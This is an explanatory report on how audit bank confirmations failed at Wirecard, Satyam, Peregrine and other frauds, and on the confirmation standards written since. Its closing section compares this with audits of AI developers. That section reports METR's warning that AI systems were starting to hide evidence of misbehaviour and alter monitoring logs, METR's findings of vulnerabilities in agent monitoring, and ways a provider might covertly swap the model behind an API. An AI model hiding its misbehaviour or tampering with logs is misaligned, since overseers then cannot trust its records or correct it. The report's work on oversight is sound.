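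Shareholders can still sue EY individually over breaches of audit duties, so the decision mostly moves the dispute into separate lawsuits. Investors' lawyers welcomed the decision and want to restart the suits that courts had put on hold, according to *BGH beendet Musterverfahren gegen EY im Fall Wirecard* (2026). But an investor with a small loss may have to spend more on suing a large audit firm than the suit could recover. Parliament has since changed the law so that an audit opinion now counts as public market information, which helps investors in later scandals but not in this one.

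Lenders have had more success on procedure. A bank that lent to Wirecard sued EY over its audit opinions, and the lower courts stayed the suit until the model case was decided. The BGH reversed this in February 2026 because the bank was suing as a lender, not as an investor. Glade Michel Wirtz's *Zum Anwendungsbereich des KapMuG* (2026) points out that EY must now defend itself in two sets of proceedings, and that a single regional court has to work through questions that were also before the Bavarian court.

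In the ruling that could matter most, the BGH decided in December 2025 that auditors must tell an audited company what is in their audit files and let it inspect them, according to the law firm SZA. Jaffé had asked for EY's files in September 2020, and then went to court for a list of what those on the 2016 to 2019 audits contained. Until the ruling, EY largely controlled the best evidence about its own work, much as Wirecard had controlled the evidence about its cash. Jaffé sued EY for €1.5 billion in 2023 and must show much more than carelessness to get past the cap. The working papers are the most likely place to find out what EY's staff thought at the time.

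### The trial of Markus Braun

EY is not a defendant in the Munich criminal trial of Wirecard managers Braun, Oliver Bellenhaus and Stephan von Erffa, which began in December 2022. After more than 300 days of hearings, the court plans to give its verdict on 14 January 2027, the Rhein-Zeitung reported on 3 December 2026. Before then, prosecutors will request sentences and Braun intends to take a full day for his closing words, according to Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026).

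The parties at the trial accept that there was a fraud worth billions but dispute who committed it. In November, Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess in München* (2026) reported Braun's claim that Jan Marsalek, who is still a fugitive, deceived him. The judges appear unconvinced. In September they picked apart his claim to be a victim, and *Wirecard-Prozess* (2026), a report by the news agency dpa-AFX, said a long prison sentence for him had come closer.

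A conviction would strengthen EY's argument that Wirecard's top managers set out to deceive it. It would not show that EY responded properly to the warnings it received, because an auditor can be negligent even when managers commit fraud. An acquittal of Braun would not help EY show this either, since somebody at Wirecard still supplied the trustee with the false figures. The judges' findings about individual documents may be more useful than the verdict to the civil courts, which must decide what EY saw, when it saw it, and how suspicious it should have looked.

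## Would asking the bank directly have been enough?

Asking the bank directly would almost certainly have been enough at Parmalat, since Bank of America denied the account once it was asked. Wirecard is a harder case, because EY wrote directly to the trustee, who lied. In other frauds, auditors mailed the letters themselves and still got false answers, or got a true answer and disregarded it.

### Satyam

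On 7 January 2009, B. Ramalinga Raju, chairman of the Indian software company Satyam Computer Services, e-mailed a confession to SEBI, India's securities regulator. Satyam's books showed ₹5,361 crore in cash (a crore is ten million), and ₹5,040 crore of it did not exist. The PCAOB (2011) put the overstatement at about $1 billion.

Satyam's auditors were Indian firms in the PricewaterhouseCoopers network. SEBI's *In the Matter of Price Waterhouse and Ors*, a January 2018 order, describes how they confirmed Satyam's cash, most of which was supposedly in fixed deposits at five banks. Each quarter an audit manager signed a request on the audit firm's letterhead, and Satyam sent it to the bank with its own cover letter.

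Some of the banks' replies nevertheless came straight to the auditors' office, and those were accurate. Others came through Satyam, on what looked like the banks' letterheads, and gave far larger sums. For September 2008, BNP Paribas confirmed ₹8.64 crore directly, while a letter that Satyam handed over listed the deposits as ₹468 crore. The auditors added the two figures, and the total, ₹476.64 crore, matched Satyam's books.

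The auditors said they had taken the letters to cover deposits at two branches of the same bank. SEBI pointed out that they had never received direct letters from more than one branch of any bank. Nothing in the letters from Satyam limited them to a single branch. They gave one total with no account numbers, although the auditors had asked for those, and a letter supposedly from ICICI Bank did not mention Satyam. The auditors could have sent BNP Paribas a copy of the larger letter and asked whether it was real.

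Satyam's main current account was at the New York branch of Bank of Baroda. The books showed ₹1,783 crore there, but the true balance was ₹51 crore. The bank told SEBI that it had never received a request from the auditors. A Satyam employee in the United States dealt with the bank instead. The auditors had confirmations for only 12 of 34 quarters, and these were apparently photocopies of e-mails. The auditors did write directly to several banks where Satyam kept little or nothing.

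The audit firms denied any part in the fraud, and on appeal a tribunal overturned SEBI's ban on them in 2019. But they had themselves said that Satyam sent out the confirmation requests for the fixed deposits. The SEC (2011) found that staff across the Indian firms "routinely relinquished control of the delivery and receipt of cash confirmations" to their clients. The auditors were therefore probably following their usual practice with Satyam rather than making an exception under pressure, even though their own manual included a warning that a client could withhold or alter replies it handled.

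### Peregrine Financial

Auditors can avoid Satyam's problem by posting the letters themselves, but the case of Peregrine Financial Group, an American futures broker, shows why that may not be enough. Peregrine had to keep its customers' money in a separate account, and it claimed to have more than $200 million of it at U.S. Bank in Cedar Falls, Iowa. From 2005 the account actually held about $15.7 million on average, according to the US futures regulator's suit against the bank, the CFTC's *Complaint Seeking Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2013). Peregrine's owner, Russell Wasendorf, had taken more than $215 million.

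Peregrine's outside auditor, Jeannie Veraja-Snelling, worked alone. She mailed the confirmation request, but she let Peregrine's accounting staff fill it in, choose the recipient and supply the envelope, according to an order announced by the CFTC (2013). The envelope went to a post office box that Wasendorf secretly controlled. He forged a bank employee's signature on the form and returned it.

The National Futures Association (NFA), the industry's own regulator, also posted its requests to that box, using an address from a letter that appeared to come from the bank. In *Testimony of Daniel J. Roth* (2012), the NFA's president told the US Senate that banks often use post office boxes for confirmation requests. That is a fair reason not to have suspected the address, but it doesn't explain why the NFA relied on a document that Wasendorf could have forged when it could have telephoned the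 branch.

In May 2011 one of the NFA's forms reached a real banker anyway. According to the CFTC, she filled in the true balance, $7.1 million, and returned the form to the NFA. She also told Wasendorf, who had banked there for over 30 years, and gave him a copy. He changed the figure to $218,650,550 and sent that version to the NFA too.

The NFA accepted the second version. It later asked Berkeley Research Group, a consulting firm, to review its audits, and Attain Alternatives' *PFGBest Update* (2013), a broker's blog post, summarises the findings. The junior auditor took the "corrected" copy without question and assumed that the supervisor would deal with it, but the supervisor had never compared the bank's figure with Peregrine's. Wasendorf apparently needed no excuse, whereas at Wirecard somebody had to invent a distinction between "direct cash" and "trustee cash".

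The review also found that the NFA's staff had carried out the required audit steps competently and that Wasendorf's forgeries were convincing. Both findings are compatible with the lapse of May 2011. A checklist can require a confirmation on file, and the NFA had one. But 18 of the 23 people who had audited Peregrine since 1995 had joined straight from college, and someone in that position may be reluctant to tell a supervisor that $211 million is missing.

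In June 2012 the NFA told Peregrine that it was switching to online bank confirmations, which the firm had to authorise. Wasendorf authorised this on Sunday 8 July. The next day he attempted suicide and left a note confessing. The NFA had Peregrine's staff go to the bank and put the manager on the phone, and the manager said the account held about $5 million.

So the electronic system seems to have ended Wasendorf's fraud before the system had even returned a balance. He could not intercept a request sent through it, and he knew what the bank would answer. The NFA's chairman said the NFA had stopped the fraud by insisting on the authorisation. Attain Alternatives gave the NFA less credit, because an NFA director had told the reviewers that Bank of America stopped accepting paper confirmations some time after 2008, which pushed the NFA towards electronic ones.

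Sending the request to the bank's correct address might not have been enough. The CFTC alleged that U.S. Bank's computer system contained a note, made at Wasendorf's request, that the bank was not to confirm the account's balance. Bank secrecy rules usually let a customer give such an instruction. An auditor who learned of it would have had good reason to stop the audit.

### Longtop

Longtop Financial Technologies made software for Chinese banks. Its shares traded in New York and were worth $2.4 billion at their peak, according to a New York Times column quoted by China Digital Times. The column also reported that Longtop's auditor, Deloitte's Shanghai firm, had obtained confirmations directly from the banks, but the confirmations were false.

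Deloitte's resignation letter, reprinted by Going Concern, describes what happened when the firm went back to Longtop's banks in May 2011. Bank staff gave balances significantly different from those in the earlier confirmations, and they mentioned large loans that appeared neither in those confirmations nor in Longtop's books. Deloitte began a formal second round on 17 May, but Longtop officials, including the chief operating officer, stopped it within hours. The company phoned banks to claim that Deloitte was not its auditor, and its staff seized confirmation papers on the banks' premises. Longtop staff also threatened to keep Deloitte's people in the company's offices unless the auditors left their files behind. Deloitte resigned on 22 May, according to the SEC.

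The second round may have alarmed Longtop when the first had not because Deloitte went to the banks' headquarters this time, after earlier relying on local branches. RealClearMarkets' *Chinese Frauds Fooled Even Big Investors* (2011) inferred this change. If so, branch employees had most likely lied for a customer, though somebody could also have swapped documents inside a branch without the manager's knowledge, as Longtop's staff were evidently able to get at papers there. Either way, Deloitte needed an answer from people in the bank whom Longtop could not reach. EY found the same in Manila, where a branch employee vouched for Wirecard's balances and the banks' boards denied them.

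### Kangde Xin

An auditor can reach an honest bank through a secure channel and still be misled if they ask the wrong question. Kangde Xin, a Chinese maker of plastic film, failed to repay about 1 billion yuan of debt in January 2019 while reporting some 15 billion yuan in cash. It said 12.2 billion yuan of this cash was at a branch of Bank of Beijing, and the bank's website showed such a balance.

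But Kangde Xin's parent company had a cash-pooling agreement with the branch. Under such an agreement, the bank moves each subsidiary's deposits into the parent's account and records how much each subsidiary has paid in. Suppose a subsidiary deposits 100 million yuan and the bank transfers it to the parent the same day. The subsidiary may still see a balance of 100 million, although its own account is empty. Whether it gets the money back depends on what the parent has done with it.

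Many corporate groups pool their cash, mainly so that one subsidiary need not borrow while another has money to spare. The agreement was therefore not suspicious in itself, but it changed what the displayed figure meant. An auditor who logged in to the bank's real website and saw 12.2 billion yuan would have had excellent evidence of what the company had paid into the pool. To find out what the company could spend, the auditor would also have had to ask how much it could withdraw that day without anyone else's consent, and whether the account belonged to a pool or served as security for someone's loan. KPMG raised much the same question about Wirecard's escrow money.

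### Six ways to fail

The cases give six ways in which a bank confirmation can go wrong. No single check covers all of them.

| What goes wrong | Where it happened | Check | What the check costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone forges the reply | Parmalat | Call the person who supposedly signed it, through the bank's switchboard | A few minutes, if the bank has permission to talk |
| The company carries the request or the reply | Satyam | Send every request and receive every reply without the company's help | Staff time, and weeks of chasing slow banks |
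| The request goes to a false address | Peregrine | Find the address independently, or use an electronic service that has verified the bank | A search for each bank, or a fee for each request; some banks are not on any service |
| The confirming party lies | Wirecard; probably Longtop | Ask a second source that the company cannot influence, such as the bank's headquarters or the bank behind a trustee | The customer's written consent, delay, and possibly a quarrel with the client |
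| The answer is true but the question is wrong | Kangde Xin | Ask about withdrawals, pledges and pooling; for very large sums, have the company move some of the money | A longer form that clerks may leave half empty; a transfer can disrupt the business |
| The auditor explains a true answer away | Satyam, Peregrine, Wirecard | Take the contradiction to the confirming party before telling the company, and have a senior colleague outside the audit team review it | Delay, and many false alarms |

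An auditor can guard against forgery, interception and false addresses with clerical care. This takes little effort, and a reviewer can easily check afterwards whether the auditor looked up the address. A lying trustee is harder to guard against, because the auditor has to decide in advance that the trustee's word isn't good enough, and then insist on better evidence from a client who may feel insulted and can hire another firm.

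Explaining away a true answer is in some respects the worst failure on the list, because the auditor already has the correct information. Better technology would not obviously have helped. However securely BNP Paribas had sent its figure of ₹8.64 crore, an auditor willing to add ₹468 crore to it would have reached the same total.

### What a clean letter is worth

A small calculation shows how much depends on who handles the letter. All the figures in it are illustrative.

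Suppose auditors check 10,000 bank balances by confirmation letter, and 200 of them (2%) are fictitious. A letter is clean if it agrees with the company's books. If 98% of genuine balances yield clean letters and the rest yield innocent mismatches, the 9,800 genuine balances yield 9,604 clean letters.

If the company handles the letters, a fictitious balance yields a clean letter 95% of the time. That adds another 190, for a total of 9,794 clean letters, of which about 1.9% are for money that does not exist. The auditor started with a 2% chance of fraud, so has learned almost nothing. If the auditor handles the letters and a fictitious balance yields a clean one only 5% of the time, 10 of 9,614 clean letters are false, or about 0.1%.

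Who handles the letters affects the mismatches even more. When the company handles them, there are 206 mismatches, and only 10, or 5%, come from fictitious balances. When the auditor does, there are 386, and 190, or 49%, come from fictitious balances. Since so few balances are fictitious to begin with, a mismatch in a letter the auditor controlled is very strong evidence of fraud. But an auditor who always accepted the client's innocent explanation would be right in about half of these cases, often enough for the habit to seem sensible. All 200 fictitious balances would then pass, and controlling the letters would have achieved nothing.

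An auditor who has to work through the company can't make up for it with more letters, because whoever forged one can forge the others. Suppose the company brings ten letters about the same balance and all are clean. A fictitious balance would yield ten clean letters about 95% of the time. A genuine balance would do so only about 82% of the time (0.98 multiplied by itself ten times), because each letter is another chance for an innocent mismatch. On these assumptions, ten clean letters slightly raise the chance of fraud, from 2% to 2.3%. Even if each letter were a separate test, all ten would lower it only to about 1.5%.

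Nobody should take that last figure literally, because a real bank that answers correctly once will probably answer correctly again. But the point about shared failure still holds, and it also applies to letters the auditor does control, such as a second letter from Citadelle's director. If the auditor instead put the same question to a source with an independent 5% chance of failing, the chance of fraud after two clean replies would drop to about 0.005%.

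The 5% is also the most optimistic number in the example, because it assumes that the auditor has the right address and that few confirming parties would lie. Where branch managers often protect large customers, a fictitious balance might yield a clean letter half the time, even if the auditor posts everything personally. A clean letter would then leave a 1% chance of fraud, ten times the chance under the 5% assumption.

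### How often confirmations catch anything

The cases that regulators publish can't provide a real figure to replace the 5%. In the release that introduced its current confirmation standard, the PCAOB (2023) reported that inspectors kept finding the same faults at large and small firms. Some auditors had not considered checking where electronic replies came from. Company staff were still handling some confirmations, a dozen years after the Satyam penalties. The SEC had also brought cases over widespread frauds that, it alleged, proper confirmations might have uncovered. One concerned a Mexican homebuilder's multibillion-dollar fraud, in which the auditors had failed to properly evaluate the replies about the company's cash.

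The release cites, as examples, four such cases in which the SEC alleged that auditors designed the confirmation badly, and eight in which it alleged that they failed to evaluate the replies or to follow up on mismatches and missing replies. The PCAOB describes the second kind of failure as more frequent. This fits Satyam, Peregrine and Wirecard, where the auditors had a true reply and did too little with it.

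But these examples come from enforcement cases, which are a skewed sample because they include only audits that went wrong and later came to light. If an honest bank's reply exposes a false balance early in an audit, the company may correct its accounts or change auditors, and no regulator publishes an order. There is also no record of managers who decided against inventing a deposit because the auditor would write to the bank. Confirmations could be preventing a great deal of fraud, and the enforcement record would look much the same. The NFA's experience hints at this, since Roth told the Senate that its staff had spotted forged bank documents in several other cases.

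Experiments avoid that problem. Since the 1970s, accounting researchers have sent real customers statements with deliberate errors in the amount owed and counted how many objected. Many customers confirmed the wrong balance, and they were less likely to object when the mistake was in their favour. The results support using forms that leave the amount blank.

Those experiments are a poor guide to bank confirmations today. They tested customers, who had no ledger to check and little reason to care. A bank's confirmation department can look the figure up, so it should be less likely to agree carelessly to a wrong one. Letters to customers have probably become less reliable since then, because many banks and other companies now advise customers not to answer unsolicited questions about their accounts, for fear of fraudulent e-mails.

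## What do auditing rules now require for cash held by others?

American auditors have had to ask a company's customers to confirm what they owe since 1939. The US standard in force until 2025 did not require auditors to ask banks to confirm the company's cash, though most did. According to the PCAOB, AS 2310 requires this in audits of fiscal years ending on or after 15 June 2025. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB modernizes audit standard for confirmation* reported that Erica Williams, who chaired the PCAOB when it adopted the standard, said it made no sense to require confirmation of customers' debts but not of cash held by third parties.

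If Parmalat's auditors had worked under AS 2310 and followed it, they would probably have discovered that the Bank of America letter was forged. Wirecard's auditors might still have accepted Citadelle's letters, because the standard lets auditors decide whether a trustee is the right party to ask.

### What AS 2310 requires

Under the PCAOB standard, the auditor "should" either get a confirmation from an outside party that knows the cash balance or look at that party's records directly. This applies when cash is a "significant account", meaning there is a reasonable possibility that it contains an error or fraud big enough to matter to investors. In PCAOB standards, "should" is close to "must", since an auditor who does something else has to demonstrate that it achieved the same objective.

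The auditor doesn't have to confirm every account. In its explanation of the rules, which the SEC published, the PCAOB suggests choosing accounts with large balances or many transactions, and accounts that the company opened or closed during the year. Wirecard's supposed accounts in Manila would have been obvious choices because they were very large and dated from December 2019.

Direct access can mean reading the balance on the bank's website. If the bank gives the auditor a read-only login, the PCAOB considers the result at least as persuasive as a confirmation. If the company supplies the login, or one of its employees logs in while the auditor watches, the PCAOB describes this only as a fallback for when a confirmation fails. The auditor might then check that the website is genuine. The distinction is sensible because a company that supplies the login could also supply a link to a fake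 site.

Some commenters on the draft wanted the PCAOB to drop the cash rule and let auditors choose whatever check suited the risk. The PCAOB kept the rule but added the direct-access option. It also removed a sentence that ranked confirmations above other evidence where there was a risk of fraud, after commenters warned that people would expect too much of confirmations. Citadelle's letters suggest that this warning was reasonable.

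The company's internal auditors may not send the requests, receive the replies or choose which balances to confirm. Many internal auditors took this restriction as a slight on their competence and independence, and the PCAOB replied that it doubted neither. The restriction makes sense even if nearly all internal auditors are honest, because they work for the company under audit.

An auditor who gets no reliable reply and uses another check instead must also reconsider the risk of fraud. The auditor may skip the other check for sums too small to affect the audit's outcome even if entirely false, but this would not have covered Wirecard's €1.9 billion. If the other check also fails, the auditor may have to qualify the opinion or decline to give one.

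The auditor must also tell the audit committee (the directors who oversee the audit) if cash poses a significant risk and the auditor neither confirmed it with the outside party nor looked at that party's records. The committee can then ask why the auditor did neither.

### How electronic platforms identify the two sides

Many banks now insist that auditors send confirmation requests through an electronic platform. On a typical platform, the operator checks that the audit firm and the bank are real, and the bank names the employees who may answer. The company authorises its bank to reply. The auditor then picks the bank from the platform's list, without needing an address from the company, and the bank replies through the platform.

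Auditors often rely on an independent accountant's report to check a platform's safeguards against tampering. If the accountant finds a fault, auditors can test other safeguards or examine the platform's logs for unauthorised access. They must also find out whether the platform verifies the addresses of the people who reply and, if it doesn't, check those addresses separately.

When a bank is not on any platform, the auditor has to write to it directly, at an address the auditor has found independently. If a bank answers only through a platform that the auditor has found unreliable, the auditor must try to reach the bank another way or, if that fails, use other evidence, such as the bank's own website.

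An auditor may not use a platform if the company being audited can override the platform's safeguards, for instance through part ownership or a contract that gives it special rights. The company might also influence who joins, for example by naming a trustee that isn't enrolled and supplying the e-mail address the platform uses to invite it. Unless the platform checks that address against another source, the company could answer the request itself, much as Peregrine's owner did from his post office box.

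Even a careful platform would have accepted Citadelle because it was a real company with a real director. Checking his identity would have shown who wrote the letters, but not whether their contents were true.

### Would AS 2310 have stopped the Parmalat letter?

The new duty to confirm cash would have changed little at Parmalat, because Grant Thornton already had what looked like a bank confirmation. The rules for sending requests and receiving replies would have mattered much more. Nobody knows how Grant Thornton's request went astray, but the standard addresses each of the likely explanations.

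The rule that auditors send requests themselves addresses what happened at Parmalat, which never posted the auditors' request, and it leaves almost no room for judgment. The rule on checking addresses, which guards against sending a request to a false address, leaves more. One commenter argued against requiring this check because it would not deter a determined fraudster. But Bank of America's New York address was easy to look up, and if the request had gone there, the bank would presumably have denied holding the money.

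If nobody sent a request, the reply could not have contained a genuine copy of one, and the standard lists a missing copy as a sign of tampering. If the letter came through Parmalat, Grant Thornton would have had to ask the bank to send it again, and the bank would have answered that it had never sent the letter.

Forgery would also be harder today because an auditor who expects Bank of America to reply through a platform should be suspicious of a letter on the bank's stationery.

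These rules don't help if the auditors are complicit, as Italian prosecutors alleged Parmalat's were. An auditor who wants to accept a false letter can also record a check that never took place.

### Was Citadelle the right party to ask?

AS 2310 covers cash held by "third parties". The PCAOB chose that term because companies also keep money with firms other than banks, such as money transfer providers. Under a literal reading of the rule, Citadelle was the third party that held Wirecard's cash, so EY would have complied by writing to Citadelle.

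A footnote in the PCAOB's explanation of its standard cites Wirecard as a potential failure to confirm cash directly with a Singapore bank. But the standard does not require an auditor to confirm cash with the bank when a trustee holds it.

The bank and the trustee may each know only half of the answer. OCBC could have said how much was in Citadelle's account, but perhaps not whether the money belonged to Wirecard. Citadelle was supposed to know whose money it was, but only OCBC's records could show independently that the money was there. So an auditor should ask both. The standard lists the existence of an asset and the company's right to it as separate facts that a confirmation can support, and it does not prevent an auditor from confirming them with different parties.

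AS 2310 gives limited protection against biased confirming parties, because auditors must consider a party's motives and independence only if they are "aware of information" about them. That provision would not have required EY to investigate who Citadelle's clients were. A separate standard requires auditors to learn about a company's related parties, such as firms its managers control, but a manager's friendship with the trustee's main client might not have counted as a related-party relationship.

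EY said it did not ask OCBC because of Singapore's secrecy law, but that explanation should have raised more doubt. The PCAOB warns that a restriction that keeps an auditor from one party may "raise questions as to the reliability" of evidence from a substitute. However, this warning appears in the PCAOB's explanation of the standard, and the standard itself contains only a more general reminder that reliability depends on the circumstances.

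The standard is clearer about Citadelle's truthful reply of March 2016, which was a confirmation exception for the whole balance. Under it, EY would have had to work out whether the reply indicated a misstatement, generally by examining information from outside the company. In the PCAOB's example, a customer confirms owing $18,000 when the books show $20,000, and the auditor looks at the customer's orders and payments to find out why. At Wirecard, the equivalent would have been bank records of the partners' payments into escrow.

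But EY might have argued that Citadelle's second letter was enough, because it was also information from outside the company. That would have been a poor reading of the rule, since EY had reason to doubt Citadelle's word, but the standard does not explicitly require a different source. The standard also would not have done much to stop Citadelle from using the letters it sent through Oliver Bellenhaus in May 2016. EY would have had to request them again directly, and Citadelle could have sent the same letters.

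AS 2310 also would not have required EY to report anything to an audit committee, because writing to the trustee would have counted as confirming the cash. The standard would therefore have given a sceptical auditor good grounds to insist on evidence from OCBC, but an auditor who trusted the trustee's letters could plausibly have claimed to comply without it.

### International, British and newer American standards

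The international standard, ISA 505, has applied to audits of periods beginning on or after 15 December 2009, so the version from the Wirecard years is still broadly current. It has no equivalent of the American cash rule. When drafting it, the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) argued that a fixed duty would make auditors send confirmation requests even when they expected no reply or an unreliable one, and that it would need exceptions for different countries.

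ISA 505 deals more explicitly with obstruction. If managers refuse to let the auditor send a request, the auditor must ask why, look for evidence that the reason is valid and consider what the refusal implies about fraud. If the reason is unreasonable, the auditor must tell the people who oversee management. Australia's auditing standards board, the AUASB, says its version of the standard conforms to ISA 505. The AUASB's *Application and Other Explanatory Material* suggests telephoning a party that answers by e-mail to check that it sent the reply, which would have helped at Parmalat but not at Wirecard.

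Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, has gone further by banning negative requests, which ask for a reply only if the recipient disagrees. AS 2310 still allows them alongside other checks. The FRC (2023) also strengthened the rules on investigating mismatches, the change most relevant to Citadelle's first reply, and added material on digital confirmations. The revision applies to periods beginning on or after 15 December 2024, and the FRC's *ISA (UK) 505* (2025) lists an updated edition from October 2025. Ireland made similar changes with the same effective date, according to CPA Ireland's *IAASA issue revised ISA (Ireland) 505*.

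In July 2026 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which sets standards for audits outside the PCAOB's remit, mostly of private companies, published its own cash rule. Auditors under its standards will have to confirm cash held by third parties unless certain conditions exist, and direct access can satisfy the requirement. The rule applies to periods ending on or after 15 December 2028, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA updates audit standards related to external confirmations*. American rules on electronic files that a company gives its auditor, such as downloaded bank statements, have also become stricter. The new requirements apply to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, according to the US profession's Center for Audit Quality (CAQ, 2025).

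The revised international fraud standard, ISA 240, applies to periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. The FRC's *Enhancing Auditor's Reports* proposed the same date for related British changes. Under the revised standard, an auditor who suspects fraud will have to question managers at least one level above those involved. At Wirecard, this would have taken EY from the head of accounting to the management board, which included Jan Marsalek, who had supplied the false wording. EY would have had to go to the supervisory board to bypass him. The requirement would have applied only if EY had first recognised the contradictory letters as a sign of possible fraud.

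The PCAOB may bring its fraud standard closer to the revised ISA 240, but its staff are still working on a plan. AS 2310 is not among the standards the PCAOB is revising, according to its *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*.

### What Germany changed after Wirecard

Germany's main response to Wirecard was the Financial Market Integrity Strengthening Act (FISG), most of which took effect on 1 July 2021. It mainly changed who supervises companies and what auditors risk if they are careless. It did not set out how auditors should confirm cash or whom they should ask.

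At the start of 2022, BaFin replaced a private panel as the investigator of suspicious company accounts. It can order forensic investigations and demand information from third parties as well as the company. These powers could help it avoid Consob's mistake of asking only Parmalat about Parmalat's cash, but it would still need foreign help to compel a bank in Singapore to provide information.

The act raised the cap on an auditor's liability for ordinary negligence at a listed company from €4 million to €16 million, and removed the cap for gross negligence. This gives auditors a stronger financial reason to insist on a bank statement. The act also required listed companies to have an audit committee and to change auditors after ten years, without the long extensions that German law had allowed. Parmalat is a reason not to expect too much from rotation, because Grant Thornton kept auditing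 its subsidiary Bonlat after the group changed its main auditor.

### Have audits improved?

PCAOB inspectors have recently found fewer serious faults at the largest firms. In 2022 and 2023, they found that the Big Four lacked enough evidence for their opinions in 26% of the audits inspected (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be*, 2026). In the 2025 inspections, the rate was 5% at both Deloitte's and EY's American firms (Ho and Flook, *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, 2026).

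These figures are poor evidence about AS 2310. They cover every kind of fault, so a firm could improve its overall rate without handling confirmations any better. The 2025 inspections also mostly examined audits of 2024 accounts, which came before the new standard took effect.

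## Which evidence does an AI developer control when it is audited?

An auditor can check a company's cash by writing to its bank, which keeps a separate record. An AI developer, by contrast, creates most of the evidence about its own models, stores it on its own computers and decides which outsiders may see it. For most questions, the developer therefore controls both the evidence and how it reaches the assessor.

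### Who audits AI developers, and who has to let them in

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, have until 31 December 2026 to hire an external auditor. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the other promises that the White House published. By the same date, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

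None of this is legally required. The companies had made the underlying commitments in a September accord with President Trump, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. The White House was considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with a firm that has not yet seen any records.

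Some outside assessment already happens, also by agreement. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, does much of it. For 2026, METR's *Updates* lists four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, pre-release tests of one OpenAI model and one Anthropic model, and three-week attempts to find weaknesses in each company's monitoring of its own AI agents. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models too, but no British statute requires developers to provide them.

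The European Union comes closest to requiring outside scrutiny. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Act doesn't require developers to hire an outside auditor, but it lets the Commission demand documents, test a model itself or through experts it appoints, and fine a company that gives incorrect or misleading answers. The Act set August 2026 as the start of those enforcement powers. A code of practice written alongside the Act commits its signatories to outside evaluation of their riskiest models, with some exceptions, but signing is optional and Meta declined.

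California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, disclose how far outsiders took part in assessing their models, and report critical incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that forged its safety evidence could therefore break the law, but SB 53 doesn't require an audit to look for the forgery. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December and effective from January 2027, contains similar disclosure duties.

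If a listed company denies its auditor access, it gets no clean opinion, and its lenders may call in their loans. The main consequence for an AI developer that denies METR access is that it goes without a METR review.

### What an assessor has to go on

| Evidence | Who creates it | Who carries it to the assessor | Which outsider also knows the fact | What a false or selective version would look like |
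|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model behind an interface | The developer | The developer's servers | Users see the replies but not which model wrote them | One version answers the assessor and another answers the public |
| Test results | The developer, or the assessor if it runs the tests | The developer's report or interface | Anyone who can repeat the test on a released model; nobody for an unreleased one | The best of many attempts, or a report without the unflattering tests |
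| Usage logs | The developer's software | The developer's staff | Each customer knows its own exchanges; nobody outside sees internal use | A sample that leaves out one team or one bad week |
| Incident logs | Monitoring software and staff | The developer's staff | A victim outside the company, if there is one and it noticed | A serious incident filed as an ordinary software bug |
| Training records | The developer's engineers | The developer's staff | Almost nobody | A genuine log from a different training run, or one with a stage missing |
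| Compute records | The developer and any cloud company it rents from | Usually the developer | Chip sellers and cloud companies know quantities, but rarely what the chips did | A correct total, with a big training run labelled as small experiments |
| Internal documents | The developer's staff | The developer's staff or lawyers | Sometimes a former employee or a regulator | The final version without its drafts, or a memo written after the request |
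| Staff interviews | Employees | The employees, usually with the company arranging the meeting | Former employees | Interviews only with people who hold the official view |

Outsiders are more likely to have a copy of incident records than of the other kinds of evidence. In September 2026, METR's president testified to the US Senate about an incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face had logs from its own computers, so OpenAI's account was not the only one available. But if an agent misbehaves entirely inside the developer's systems, no other company has a log of it.

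The AI itself may also alter the logs, a weakness that bank records lack. METR warned in October that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that companies should protect monitoring tools as carefully as any critical security system. It tested agent monitoring at Anthropic in March and at OpenAI in October, and found several new vulnerabilities each time. A developer could therefore give an assessor an incomplete log in good faith. Wirecard's accountants were in a somewhat similar position when they faithfully entered whatever figure was in the trustee's letter.

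Training records are the hardest for an outsider to check. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it relied partly on an "assurance checklist" of OpenAI's answers to questions about the model's development. Financial auditors also collect written statements from managers, but only to supplement other evidence, because the managers are the people being audited. Sato, answering a reader's question on METR's behalf, said that METR had removed details of the checklist and some longer extracts of the model's reasoning from the public report, and that none of these redactions affected its conclusions. Readers therefore can't see exactly what assurances OpenAI gave.

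A developer can control an interview less easily than a document. An assessor can ask a follow-up question that nobody prepared for, and can compare what two people say about the same week. But an employee may own shares in the company and will keep working there after the assessor leaves. Current staff also don't know everything, and the people who objected most strongly to a decision may have left.

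### Can an outsider tell which model is answering?

Most assessors, like most customers, reach a model through an API, sending text to the developer's servers and getting text back. The model's name is a label that the provider attaches to the service.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai et al., 2025) examines whether a user can detect a provider that covertly swaps the model. A provider would usually do this to save money, because a smaller model costs less to run, though it might also redirect requests when its servers are busy. The paper considers providers that serve a compressed copy of the right model (quantisation, which stores the model's numbers with less precision), mix replies from two models at random, or recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model. Cai and colleagues found that methods relying on text alone are weak against subtle or adaptive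 cheating. Tests work better when the provider also reveals the probability the model assigned to each word, but many providers don't, and one that was cheating would have reason to stop revealing it.

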